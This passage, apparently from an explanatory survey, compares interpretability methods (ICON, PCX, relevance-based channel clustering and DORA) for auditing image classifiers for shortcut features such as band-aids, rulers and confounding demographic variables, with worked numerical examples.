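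Convention also partly explains why its results are sparse. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two standardised variables, the true diagnosis and a shortcut, which have a correlation of 0.6. Both matter equally, but whichever comes first is credited with 80% of the variance, leaving 20% for the other. A tiny difference in the data decides the order. Crediting the shared variance to the first variable reduces false alarms, but it can also make a real shortcut look minor.

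ICON has a clear advantage for concepts that people can't see in pictures. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, and it was right 60.0% of the time. ICON attributed more of the output to the person's sex than to any other concept. After they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. A reader looking at a prototype illustrated with brain scans would be unlikely to think of sex as the explanation.

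Nobody has compared the two methods directly, since none of ICON's baselines clusters relevances. They would also work well in sequence. An auditor could use PCX to find a possible shortcut that no one had thought of, label a few hundred images for it, and then use ICON to check whether it still matters after accounting for the diagnosis and the other artifacts.

### Clustering concepts instead of images

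The relevances for a class form a table with one row per image and one column per channel. PCX groups the rows, and Pahde and colleagues also group the columns, so that channels are close together if the network uses them on the same images. They measure the cosine distance between every pair of columns, draw a two-dimensional map of the channels, and look for groups far from the rest.

For example, two channels might have relevances of (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.15, 0, 0) on four images of skin lesions, the first two of which contain a band-aid. The cosine similarity between these channels is 1. A third channel, which responds to the lesion, has relevances of (0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6), and its similarity to each of the other two is 0.18. On the map, the two band-aid channels would be next to each other and away from the lesion channel.

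In a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma, this method revealed separate groups of channels for band-aids, rulers and a bluish tint. The auditor still has to name the groups from example images, but a group of ten channels provides more evidence than a single channel. The method requires redundancy, which weakens a concept when PCX clusters images, because a concept with only one channel can't form a group. The same calculation works for directions in activation space other than individual channels.

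Data-Agnostic Representation Analysis (DORA) compares channels without using the training images. For each channel, it generates pictures that activate the channel strongly and records how strongly the other channels respond to them. It treats two channels as similar if they respond to each other's pictures. On the same melanoma network, DORA found groups of channels for rulers and for white hair. DORA uses only activations, so a group it finds may have no effect on the diagnosis.

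Grouping channels by relevance might find rare shortcuts that PCX misses. Suppose a watermark appears in 13 of 1,300 images, and two channels each have a relevance of 0.2 on those images and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the others. The two channels have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, because the 13 images outweigh the noise. PCX groups images instead, and 13 images would probably be too few to get their own prototype. No experiment has tested this with a shortcut that rare.

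Pahde and colleagues report that dominant artifacts, such as the planted timestamp and the constant ECG signal, may not stand out clearly as outlier concepts, and they recommend PCX for such cases. PCX and the search for outlier concepts start from the same relevances, so an auditor who has computed them for one can run the other with little extra work.
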